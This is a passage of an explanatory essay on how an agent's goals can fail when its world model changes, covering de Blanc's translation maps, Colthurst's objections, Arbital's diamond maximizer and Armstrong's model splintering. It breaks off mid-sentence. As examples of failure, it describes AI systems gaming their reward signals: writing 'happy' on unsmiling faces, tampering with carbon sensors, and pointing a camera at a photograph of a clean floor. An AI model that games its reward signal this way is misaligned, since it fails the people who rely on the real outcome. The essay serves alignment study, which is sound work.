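# Model splintering and ontological crisis: how an agent's values can fail when its world model is refined or replaced

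## What are the two problems, and why does a goal depend on a world model?

Ontological crisis and model splintering are two ways an agent's goal can become unclear when its understanding of the world improves. In an ontological crisis, the agent adopts a new account of what the world consists of, and its goal refers to things that are not in that account. In model splintering, properties that used to occur together stop doing so, and a goal that fitted all of them now has several conflicting interpretations. Both terms come from research on AI alignment, which tries to make artificial intelligence act in line with what people want, but humans face the same difficulties. For example, a believer whose plans all rest on serving God, and who then stops believing, has to work out which of those plans still make sense.

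### Agents, world models and goals

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "agent" broadly, to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. A robot that cleans a kitchen floor, for example, needs some way to predict what will happen if it turns left or runs its brush. Whatever it uses to make these predictions is its *world model*. Suppose the model divides the floor into two hundred tiles, records each tile as clean or dirty, and tracks the robot's position and battery charge. The model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and properties it uses to describe the kitchen, including the tiles, the robot, the battery and their properties. A *feature* is any property to which the model can assign a value, such as the cleanliness of tile 57. A *state* assigns a value to every feature at once, and so describes the kitchen as completely as this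 model can.

The robot also needs a goal. Theorists usually write a goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for the states the agent should prefer. (In machine learning the more common name is *reward function*.) For the robot, the number could simply be the count of clean tiles. To choose an action *a*, the robot considers each state *s* that might result, multiplies the probability of that state by its utility, and adds up the products:

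expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities P come from the world model and the utilities U from the goal, but the same *s* appears in both, so the sum makes sense only if the model and the goal describe the world in the same terms.

Now suppose the robot gets a better camera and a new model that represents grains of flour, films of grease and the grooves between the tiles. The new model predicts the robot's surroundings more accurately, but it has no feature called "clean". Its probabilities range over the new states, while the utility function still accepts only the old ones, so the robot cannot compute expected utility. A person or a procedure has to decide what should count as a clean tile in the new model. It might be a low weight of dirt, no visible dirt, or few bacteria, and the choice would change how the robot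 cleans.

Larger goals depend on models in the same way. "Save lives" and "make money" refer to lives and money, which are features of people's everyday models of the world. A list of the positions of every particle on Earth would in some sense be complete, but neither lives nor money would appear in it.

De Blanc says that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, so trying to avoid the trouble by never letting the model change would limit the agent. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a related point in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He says that a gain in an AI system's capabilities can be thought of as a change, presumably an improvement, in its world model. If so, the systems whose goals matter most will also have the models that change most, and Armstrong expects things to go badly wrong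 if the goals stay as their designers first wrote them.

A subtler solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which don't depend on its model. The robot's camera delivers the same kind of signal whether the robot's model describes tiles or grains of flour. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, whatever it comes to believe about their source. De Blanc accepts that this avoids the problem but finds it unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. The owner of the kitchen wants a clean floor, but a robot whose goal is defined only by its camera input could do just as well by pointing the camera at a photograph of a clean floor.

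### Ontological crisis

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In the agent's ontology, the world consists of moving atoms, and a region's temperature depends on how its atoms move, so the designer can write the goal as a utility function over the movements of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical ontology with a quantum one. In quantum physics, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly bounded objects, and the agent's new model may not refer to them at all. The utility function would then lack the input it needs.

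The agent has an old ontology O₀ and a utility function U that assigns a real number to each state of O₀. It comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, is more accurate, but U assigns no number to any state of O₁. The agent can therefore predict what its actions will do, perhaps better than before, but cannot rank the results. De Blanc calls this a crisis because the agent must resolve it before it can make any plans towards its goal.

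Physicists can describe temperature in quantum terms, so a competent engineer could repair this particular goal by hand. The agent can learn from experiments that the quantum model predicts better, but those experiments do not show it which quantum states its designer would have wanted. De Blanc looks for a general procedure for making such repairs. It uses a translation map, a function from the states of the new ontology to those of the old, which lets the agent keep evaluating its original goal.

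### Model splintering

In the standard example of splintering, which Armstrong describes on AXRP, an AI system learns from images of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and images of unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on which of the two kinds of image it has. The expression and the word always agree in these images, so they give the system no basis for distinguishing the two. Later the system becomes able to change the text on the images it produces, and some images show an unsmiling face with the word "happy".

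The intended goal could be to reward smiling faces or to reward the written word. Both candidates give the same score on every original image, so those images can't show which one is right. On the new images they give opposite scores. If the designer wanted happy people, a system that has learned to reward the word can now collect its full reward by writing "happy" on pictures of miserable people. Armstrong offers the example as a toy version of *wireheading*, in which an agent gets its reward by tampering with the signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to indicate.

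This system still has its concepts of faces, smiles and words, and either candidate goal returns a number for every new image. That makes the failure harder to notice than the temperature agent's. An agent whose utility function accepts none of its new states will stall or report an error, unless its designers have given it some fallback, but a system that has settled on the written word as its goal will carry on as before.

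*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer co-written by Armstrong, gives a general reason to expect such cases. It argues that every human concept, apart from those that mathematics can capture, refers to a collection of correlated features, and that the concept's label stops fitting well when the correlations break. The primer supports this sweeping claim more with examples than with argument, but the examples are good. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the stopping of the heart. A stopped heart was easy to detect, and it came with the other signs of death: the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police robot with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons even though their patients soon recovered.

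### Four terms

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman at first used "model splintering" for several related ideas, and later separated them into four:

- *Model splintering* is the breakdown of features or concepts that were valid in one world model, on the move to another.
- *Value splintering* is what happens when a goal, reward function or preference becomes invalid as a result of model splintering.
- *Concept extrapolation* means carrying a feature or concept over from the old world model into the new one.
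- *Value extrapolation* is the same operation applied to a goal, a reward function or a preference.

The history of how death is defined gives an example of each. Heart surgery splintered the concept of death. It would also have splintered a value for a machine tasked with preventing deaths, because the machine would no longer have a clear instruction about a patient on the operating table. Doctors and lawyers extrapolated the concept when they adopted brain death as the general definition, and a machine that revised its task in the same way would be extrapolating a value. Franklin and colleagues point out that the definition would have to change again if medicine learned to rebuild damaged brains.

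The terms are used more loosely than they are defined. In the case of death, the world itself changed, because surgeons learned to restart a heart. In other cases, the agent only learns something new about an unchanged world. The primer uses "model splintering" for both, and Armstrong describes the system in the smiling faces example as having gained either a new power or new knowledge. The effect on the agent's goal can be the same, because in both cases two features that used to vary together now vary separately in the agent's model.

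Having separate names for the two problems is useful when an agent's goal is about its inputs. AIXI's reward channel would still exist after any revolution in physics, so an agent of that kind never faces an ontological crisis over its goal. But the channel can stop tracking whatever it was measuring. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI system whose purpose is to reduce carbon emissions and whose value function depends on the carbon dioxide concentration recorded by a network of sensors. While the sensors work, a low reading indicates a low concentration. Once the system finds that it can interfere with the sensors, it can produce a low reading without lowering the concentration. This is value splintering, even though the system's view of what the world is made of hasn't changed. Much the same worry led de Blanc to reject goals about inputs a dozen years earlier.

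### How the ideas developed

The older idea is ontological crisis. De Blanc discussed it with Roko Mijic in 2009 and published a paper on it in May 2011 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. De Blanc called the paper's method ad hoc, hoped to open the subject for others, and suggested studying how humans reinterpret their values when their ontology changes.

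Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, asked in *Diamond maximizer* (2015) how one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond seems easy to specify as carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, but a problem arises if the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects and the agent later discovers that an atom consists of electrons around a nucleus, which has parts of its own. The agent must stay directed at the same facts in the outside world while its representation of them changes, and Yudkowsky called the task of ensuring this the *ontology identification problem*. It is harder than de Blanc's worked case, in which the agent has both ontologies and needs a map from one to the other, because Yudkowsky's programmers must write the goal before anyone knows what the later model will look like.

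Armstrong introduced model splintering in 2020, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, as a problem that arises whenever an AI system moves from one imperfect model to another. The proposal included a formal account of models in terms of features, environments and probabilities, general enough to cover both small changes of model and revolutions in physics. In 2022 Armstrong and Gorman, by then at the Oxford company Aligned AI, drew the four distinctions above. The work became known as concept extrapolation, after the remedy, while "model splintering" remained in use for the problem. The label changed again in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), which uses the term "value generalisation" and argues that AI alignment depends on it.

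Armstrong places the two problems on a single continuum. At one end, he told AXRP, is the question of whether a car is still a car after someone has painted it a new colour, which has one trivial answer. At the other end are changes of ontology, and in the most extreme of these it is unclear what to do at all. On this view, de Blanc's temperature agent and the system with the smiling faces have the same problem, though one has it much more severely, and a method that handles small splinterings might, with enough work, be extended to handle a new physics. But the examples leave it unclear whether ontological crisis and model splintering are different problems or differ only in severity. The temperature agent's utility function gives no answer in the new model, while the images leave two candidate goals, each of which gives an answer in every case. A translation map would supply the temperature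 agent's missing answer, but it is hard to see what there is to translate in the case of the images, since the old words all still apply and the open question is which of them the designer meant.

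## How is a goal translated when the whole ontology is replaced?

The old and new models of de Blanc's agent may have no objects in common, but they describe the same agent, with the same sensors and the same possible actions. De Blanc's method uses these shared sensors and actions to pair up the states of the two models so that predictions made in one model, translated into the other, are nearly right. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

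### Finite state models

The method applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The model then produces a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the new state. De Blanc assumes that replacing the ontology changes the set of states but not the lists of actions and sensor readings.

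A few matrices describe such a model completely. Each action *x* has a *transition matrix* Tˣ, whose column *j* lists the probability of each next state if the agent takes action *x* in state *j*. The model also has one *output matrix* A, whose column *j* lists the probability of each sensor reading in state *j*.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it walks into the end of the corridor it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A subscript 0 marks the old model, and these are its matrix for the action "right" and its output matrix:

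```
        0 0 0 0               1 0 0 0   left end
T₀ᴿ  =  1 0 0 0       A₀  =   0 1 1 0   neither end
        0 1 0 0               0 0 0 1   right end
        0 0 1 1
```

The second column of T₀ᴿ has its 1 in the third row because a step right from square 2 leads to square 3. The two middle columns of A₀ are identical because squares 2 and 3 look the same to the agent. It can tell them apart only by keeping track of its moves. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 0, 0, 0 and 1 to the four squares.

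### The translation map

The agent applies the translation map, φ, to a new state and then applies its old utility function, U, to the result. Its new utility function is therefore the composition U∘φ. De Blanc makes φ stochastic, so that it assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The natural way to score a new state *j* is then to average over that distribution:

U′(*j*) = Σᵢ φ(*i*, *j*) × U(*i*)

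De Blanc sets three conditions on φ. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states changes nothing. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning they are the same model under different names, φ should be an exact one-to-one matching of their states. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly such a matching. De Blanc concedes that the second condition may seem irrelevant, since no agent needs to swap a model for a copy of itself, but keeps it as a special case of the third.

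The argument for expecting the two models to be near copies is that both describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other. This is reasonable for two corridors of slightly different lengths, but weaker for classical and quantum physics, which predict the same results for many measurements while describing very different underlying things.

Ignoring the names of states can also leave the translation of a goal ambiguous. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to lie heads up, and nothing it can see or do depends on the coin. Its old and new models each have a heads state and a tails state that behave identically. Matching heads with heads fits the structure of the models no better than matching heads with tails, but the second match would make the agent want tails.

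### How the method scores a map

An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc introduces a second map, from old states to new. This map is written φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse of φ. The method searches for the pair of maps that together behave most like an isomorphism.

De Blanc measures this with an approximate version of *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move the other makes, so that an observer can't tell them apart. In de Blanc's version, φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the result of action *x*, and φ⁻¹ translates that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ (read from right to left) should be close to T₁ˣ. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way. The two models should also predict similar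 observations for the agent, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

"Close" here means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution *q* approximates another, *p*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₖ *p*(*k*) log( *p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*) )

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. It grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under *p*, and it is infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. To compare two matrices, de Blanc computes the divergence for each pair of columns and adds the results, treating a model's own predictions as *p* and the translated ones as *q*. The best maps are those that minimise the total:

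Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of A₁φ⁻¹, but the matrices in those products have incompatible dimensions. In the corridor, each column of A₀φ has three entries, one per sensor reading, while φ⁻¹ can only multiply columns of four entries, one per old square. The formula above follows the paper's prose, which describes the comparison correctly.

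In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asks why de Blanc chose this divergence. It is asymmetric, since D(*p* ‖ *q*) and D(*q* ‖ *p*) generally differ, and the reader wonders whether an agent using it would change ontologies erratically. Exchanging the old and new models doesn't change the total, however, because the total includes the simulation of each model by the other. De Blanc gives no argument for choosing this divergence over other measures.

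Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, offers an alternative that is symmetric throughout. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state *s* of one model and a state *s*′ of another:

d(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { |R₁(*s*, *a*) − R₂(*s*′, *a*)| + γ W(P₁(· | *s*, *a*), P₂(· | *s*′, *a*)) }

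R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the two models, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one model's distribution over next states into the other's. Tao and colleagues prove that d is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality across three models. They also prove that the best total reward an agent can expect from *s* differs from the best it can expect from *s*′ by at most d(*s*, *s*′).

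De Blanc's agent can't use this distance as it stands, because it doesn't have R₂, the reward in the new model. Deleting the reward term would make every state count as equivalent to every other, because the calculation starts with every distance at zero and, without rewards to separate the states, each round returns zero again. Replacing the reward term with the difference between predicted sensor readings would produce something much closer to de Blanc's criterion.

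### The corridor with five squares

The agent now discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks it should most plausibly still go to the right end. He sees a weaker case for stopping one square short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought, but any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The search found several local optima, maps that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere. This was the best φ after ten runs:

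| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old square 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old square 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map matches each end with the same end of the old world, and each end's neighbour with that end's old neighbour. The new middle square has no counterpart, so φ splits it almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3. Only old square 4 has any utility under the original goal, so the new squares get utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as shown in the bottom row of the table. The agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

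This is an easy test, because the right end has a sensor reading of its own and any map that respects the sensors will match the two right ends. An interior square is harder. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four squares. De Blanc doesn't work this case out, but the published matrix gives the answer. The old utilities are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the new ones are the third row of the table:

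U′ = (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)

The fourth square is now the best place to be, and the middle square is worth about half as much. The method has in effect translated "the third square" as "one step from the right end". The designer might well have meant that, but a designer counting from a door at the left end would have wanted the middle square.

The half-valued square also affects what the agent does. De Blanc's agent can only move left or right, so it can't stay on an interior square and has to step off and come back. In the four-square corridor it makes no difference which way it steps, because squares 2 and 4 are both worth nothing. In the five-square corridor the agent does better by alternating between square 4 and the half-valued square 3 than between squares 4 and 5. This preference for one side wasn't in the original goal and arises only from the uncertainty in how φ maps the middle square.

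De Blanc notes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. For the middle square this is too generous. According to the published figures, an agent that starts there and translates both ways ends up on the middle square with probability 0.276, and on the squares to either side with probabilities 0.360 and 0.355. (In the matrix for the opposite round trip, an entry printed as 0.137 should be 0.001. As printed, its column of probabilities adds up to more than 1.)

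Simulating a single step shows how the translation loses information. Suppose the agent moves right from the middle square of the new corridor. φ maps the middle square to old square 2 or old square 3 with about equal probability, and a step right takes the agent to old square 3 or old square 4. φ⁻¹ maps old square 4 to the new right end, and maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 or new square 3 with probability 0.283. Combining these probabilities puts the agent at the right end with probability 0.496 and on new square 4 with probability 0.360, although in the new model it is certain to be on square 4. With natural logarithms, this step adds −log 0.360, or about 1.02, to the total divergence. Some error is unavoidable because the old corridor is one step too short.

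De Blanc says that the method is computationally intractable for large ontologies, and leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors have changed. The local optima could also be a serious problem. Two agents with the same goal and the same discoveries might end up wanting different things because their searches began from different random numbers.

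De Blanc expects the programmer to specify a family of possible ontologies in advance and write the utility function for one of them. A procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone turns the agent on. People could then inspect the translations, but the method covers only the ontologies in the family. Another participant in the online discussion thinks that choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that it is premature to look for specific algorithms. That participant may be right, but the algorithm at least makes some of those problems visible, such as the need to interpret "the third square", which is hard to notice until a procedure has interpreted it.

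### Colthurst's staircase

Colthurst (2013), in *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*, makes two objections to de Blanc's approach. The smaller one is that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new ontology tends to suggest how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and also described how to combine velocities under that limit. This objection seems right for much of physics, where scientists often check a new theory by recovering the old one as an approximation. It is less clear whether it holds for a model that a machine has learned from raw data and nobody has interpreted.

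Colthurst's larger objection is that U∘φ may be well defined and still not be what the agent wants. Suppose an agent lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so that U(*x*) = *x*. It then finds that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map φ divides the new position by ten and drops the remainder, so positions 0 to 9 are all worth 0, positions 10 to 19 are worth 1, and so on up to positions 90 to 99, which are worth 9. The agent then has no reason to go past position 90, although its goal was to reach the end of the line.

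Colthurst would prefer a smooth function such as U′(*x*) = *x*/10. To get one in general, the designer would give the agent a prior over utility functions, which assigns a plausibility to each possible utility function before the agent considers its old goal. The agent would then choose the most plausible U′ for which every old state's utility equals the average of U′ over the new states that φ maps to that old state.

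The suggested *x*/10 doesn't quite satisfy this constraint. Old position 3, for example, corresponds to new positions 30 to 39, and the average of *x*/10 over those is 3.45 instead of 3. The average is 0.45 too high for every old position, so *x*/10 − 0.45 would satisfy the constraint exactly. The error doesn't matter here, because subtracting the same number from every utility never changes which action is best.

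The prior comes from what Colthurst calls *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what one's utility function should be like. They might favour functions that are smooth, so that states an agent can easily move between have similar utilities, functions that respect the symmetries of the model, or functions that a short and fast program can compute. Colthurst doesn't think that mathematics can determine which meta-preferences to use. A robot designed to be cautious about risking one resource may or may not be cautious about another that it discovers. In Colthurst's view, the designer has to supply good meta-preferences as well as a good goal.

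A reply posted beneath Colthurst's article points out that φ is stochastic. The new utility is an average over old states, so it can change gradually rather than jump as φ moves probability from one old state to the next. The published corridor matrix supports this in a small case. If the agent prefers squares further to the right, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the translated utilities are 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which rise at every step. But neither the reply nor de Blanc's paper works out the map from a hundred positions to ten, where one step covers a tenth of the distance it used to. De Blanc leaves this problem of different step sizes open.

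Colthurst would still have a point even if every staircase turned out smooth. De Blanc's φ depends only on the structure of the two models, so it would be the same whatever the agent wanted. Colthurst's translation also depends on what kinds of goal are sensible, and one would need that kind of information to decide whether "the third square" meant third from the left. But someone has to provide this information before knowing what the new ontology will be like.

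### An agent that cannot leave its ontology

De Blanc and Colthurst both assume that the agent has adopted the new ontology and needs to translate its goal into it. A designer might instead build an agent that considers only hypotheses written in the original ontology, so that its utility function always applies. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer helps show what would go wrong. Its goal of making diamond is deliberately simple, so that any remaining difficulty can't be blamed on the complexity of human values. In the simplest version, the agent also runs on a computer that nothing in the universe can affect, and it has no similar agents to deal with. Yudkowsky thinks that ontology identification is the main problem left in this version.

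Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion article, describes such an agent and calls it *AIXI-atomic*. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclear or quantum physics. Every hypothesis it can consider is a simulated universe made of classical atoms. In each simulation, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers have adjusted the simulated physics to fit everything they have observed so far. They have also told the agent how to work out what its webcam would show in any simulated universe.

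Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe, but a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest available explanation is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent goes on to maximise diamond in the universe outside this imagined computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

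AIXI-atomic has no ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because its utility function returns a number for every universe it considers. Even with a fixed ontology, it can predict quantum experiments by way of the imaginary computer, given enough computing power. The fixed ontology preserves the formula for its goal, but the formula no longer refers to the diamonds its programmers had in mind.

Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms. The description also fits an agent that believes in quantum physics but whose utility function returns the same number, *c*, for every outcome in a quantum universe. If the agent's actions can't affect which kind of universe it is in, the quantum universes add *c* times their total probability to the expected utility of every action, so they don't affect which action is best, just as if the agent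 had given them zero probability.

Suppose such an agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in a quantum universe. It will still choose a plan that makes one gram of diamond only if the universe is classical over a plan that turns a mountain into diamond only if the universe is quantum.

An agent with common sense that learned about nuclei would instead conclude that the carbon atoms it had been counting were nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would carry on making diamond. Arbital calls the task of getting an agent to do this *utility rebinding*, and says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. That seems a little unfair to de Blanc, whose φ is a candidate for small models, although it treats each state of the world as a unit and doesn't represent the parts of an atom. Identifying carbon with six-proton nuclei also leaves some details to settle, such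 as whether heavier forms of carbon should count.

Arbital suggests that people can get into a similar state. Someone who learns that everything consists of atoms and empty space may feel that this leaves no place for love or other people. Evolution attached human desires to particular mental representations, such as the way a person pictures a face or a landscape, and imagining a swarm of atoms doesn't trigger them. Colthurst makes a similar complaint about having a utility function for eating sugar and avoiding spiders but a brain that believes in quantum wave functions. Most people who accept modern physics still care about their friends, so humans must have some way of rebinding their values, but it isn't clear what it is.

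### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

The diamond maximizer's programmers could lack two pieces of knowledge. With an *unknown substrate*, they don't know what diamond is ultimately made of. They might define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, and later find that quarks are made of something else. With an *unknown representation*, they know exactly what diamond is but can't find it in the agent's model. AIXI-atomic has only an unknown substrate. Its programmers can always find the type-6 objects, but they fail because our universe isn't made of such objects.

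AIXI is an example of an agent with an unknown representation. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its sensor readings, and Arbital considers AIXI-tl, a version that limits the programs' length and running time. The programmers know what a program's output means, because it predicts the webcam's readings, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. Even if a program contained a perfect model of every atom on Earth, the programmers might still have no general way to work out from it how much diamond there is.

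*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, poses a question that covers both cases: given a goal in some ontology and a world model, how can one find the goal's ontology in the model? It notes that finding atoms in a program that uses atomic physics is very different from finding them in a program that models quantum physics. It cites de Blanc's paper as a reason to think that agents need an explicit mechanism for handling changes in ontology.

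Discoveries about the substrate are rare, but an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers any new physics, so problems with representation are likely to come first, according to Arbital. De Blanc's method is better suited to a change in representation than to a revolution in physics. It can be applied without understanding the new states, as long as their transition and output matrices are known, and two representations of the same physics are more likely to be nearly isomorphic than two theories of physics are.

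Real agents would also have models with several levels. An engineer thinks about an aeroplane in terms of wings for one purpose and atoms for another, and knows that the wings are made of atoms without modelling each one. If an agent's goal referred to diamond at a high level of its model, the agent could revise the physics at the lower levels and keep its concept of diamond. Arbital reports that no formal theory of reasoning with multi-level models exists, even for agents with unlimited computing power.

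Programmers could also write a program that searches the agent's model for anything that fits a description of diamond, and run it again whenever the model changes. The description could refer to structure, such as objects that each have six parts of one kind and are bonded to four similar objects. If several things fit, the agent could ask its programmers. But it would then have to find its programmers in the new model, which is the same problem again if its old model represented them as made of classical atoms.

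A commenter on the Arbital article thinks this last worry, and perhaps the whole problem, arises only because the example is diamond. The commenter argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees won't work for more realistic goals. A realistic system would learn what a programmer is from experience, and could relearn the concept by the same process under a new physics. The commenter accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but thinks this is a strange way to approach it.

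This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic as a picture of how anyone would build an AI system. A system that had learned about diamonds from labelled photographs would not define them in terms of type-6 objects, and it might update its concept of diamond along with its physics, as people do. But it could do so only if it had first learned the right concept, and the photographs would also fit the concept of a clear, sparkling stone.

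## What happens to a goal when features that used to coincide come apart?

Photographs of diamonds fit both the goal of making diamond and the goal of making clear, sparkling stones. Cubic zirconia satisfies only the second goal, because it sparkles but contains no carbon. Stuart Armstrong's 2020 account of model splintering describes such cases formally, using one vocabulary for world models, changes of model and goals, so one can ask whether a particular change leaves a goal with one meaning, several or none.

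### Features, environments and probabilities

In this account, a world model M is a triple (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, each with a label and a set of possible values, such as "temperature", whose possible values are the positive numbers. A feature may take several values at once or none at all. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. A *world* records, for every value of every feature, whether the feature takes that value. Most worlds are absurd, so the model also has a set E of *environments*, which are the worlds it covers. Environments have the same role as states in de Blanc's models. Q is a probability distribution over the environments and encodes the model's laws.

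*Generalised models*, a later article by Armstrong that develops the account, has a small example. For a fixed amount of gas and suitable units, the ideal gas law reduces to PV = T, where P is pressure, V is volume and T is temperature. Let P and V be whole numbers from 1 to 4, and T a whole number from 1 to 16. Any set of these 24 values counts as a world, so there are 2²⁴ worlds (nearly 17 million), including some where the pressure is both 2 and 3. Q assigns a probability of 1/16 to each of the sixteen worlds that obey the law and zero to the rest. A temperature of 7 has probability zero because no two whole numbers from 1 to 4 multiply to 7.

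Even if someone swapped the labels, Q would still show that one feature is always the product of the other two. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a mathematician, approves of the related choice to have Q record only what a model predicts, so that two sets of equations with the same predictions count as the same model. Any explicit notation for the laws would have limited the kinds of model the account could cover.

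Armstrong's article also measures how tightly the features of a model go together. It takes the entropy H of each feature, which is its uncertainty in bits, adds these up, and subtracts the entropy of the whole distribution:

Σ H(Q_f) − H(Q), summed over the features *f*

In the gas example, pressure and volume have 2 bits of entropy each and temperature has about 3.08, for a total of about 7.08 bits. Subtracting the 4 bits of entropy in their joint distribution leaves about 3.08 bits. This difference would be zero if the features were independent.

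### Refining a model

A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) usually has more features and more environments than the old one. To compare them, Armstrong uses a map q from some of the new environments, E*₀, onto the old ones. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart, but a new environment need not have an old one. The map allows the new model to answer the old model's questions. If A and B are sets of old environments, the new probability of A given B is

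Q*₀(A | B) = Q*( q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B) )

where q⁻¹(A) is the set of all new environments that q maps into A. M* is a *refinement* of M if these probabilities are at least as good as the old ones, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity that Armstrong leaves unspecified.

The full ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

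(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The numbers a and b differ from gas to gas, so the new model needs features for the kind of gas, which q discards. For one mole in a one-litre tank at 300 kelvin, the ideal law predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar for any gas. The van der Waals equation predicts about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 for helium. The carbon dioxide figure is much closer to what a gauge would show. An agent whose goal is to keep the pressure below 24 bar can keep that goal unchanged, because pressure is still a feature of the new model, and the agent now predicts it better.

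In a cleaner case that Armstrong described on AXRP, a model of identical atoms bouncing around a box can reproduce the ideal gas law as a statistical average, so moving to it adds detail without contradicting the law. More often, the detailed model also reveals errors in the old one. *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong's slides on the theory, describes most changes of model as refinements followed by improvements. An improvement keeps the features and environments but replaces Q with something better.

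The 2020 account counts a wide range of changes as refinements:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | Predicting how light bends from the sine of its angle instead of the angle |
| The model covers more environments | Moving a system from its training environment to a broader test |
| The old laws extend to new places | Applying Newton's mechanics to the solar system as well as the Earth |
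| New features interact with the old | Adding electromagnetism to Newton's mechanics |
| New features leave the old ones alone | Letting planets rotate gently in a model where they never collide |
| The features become finer | Replacing the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation |

### Rubes and bleggs

Let R be a reward function on the old environments. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new environments that agrees with R wherever q applies:

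R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

The right-hand side is de Blanc's translated goal, U∘φ, with q in place of φ. But q may leave out some of the new environments, and the equation does not constrain R* in those.

Armstrong's main example borrows two imaginary kinds of object from *Disguised Queries*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. *Rubes* are red cubes that are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. *Bleggs* are blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque.

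Suppose an agent's old model contains only perfect specimens, and its goal is to have as many rubes as possible. Counting the red objects gives the right total, and so does counting the smooth objects or the cubes. So does any weighted mixture of the three counts,

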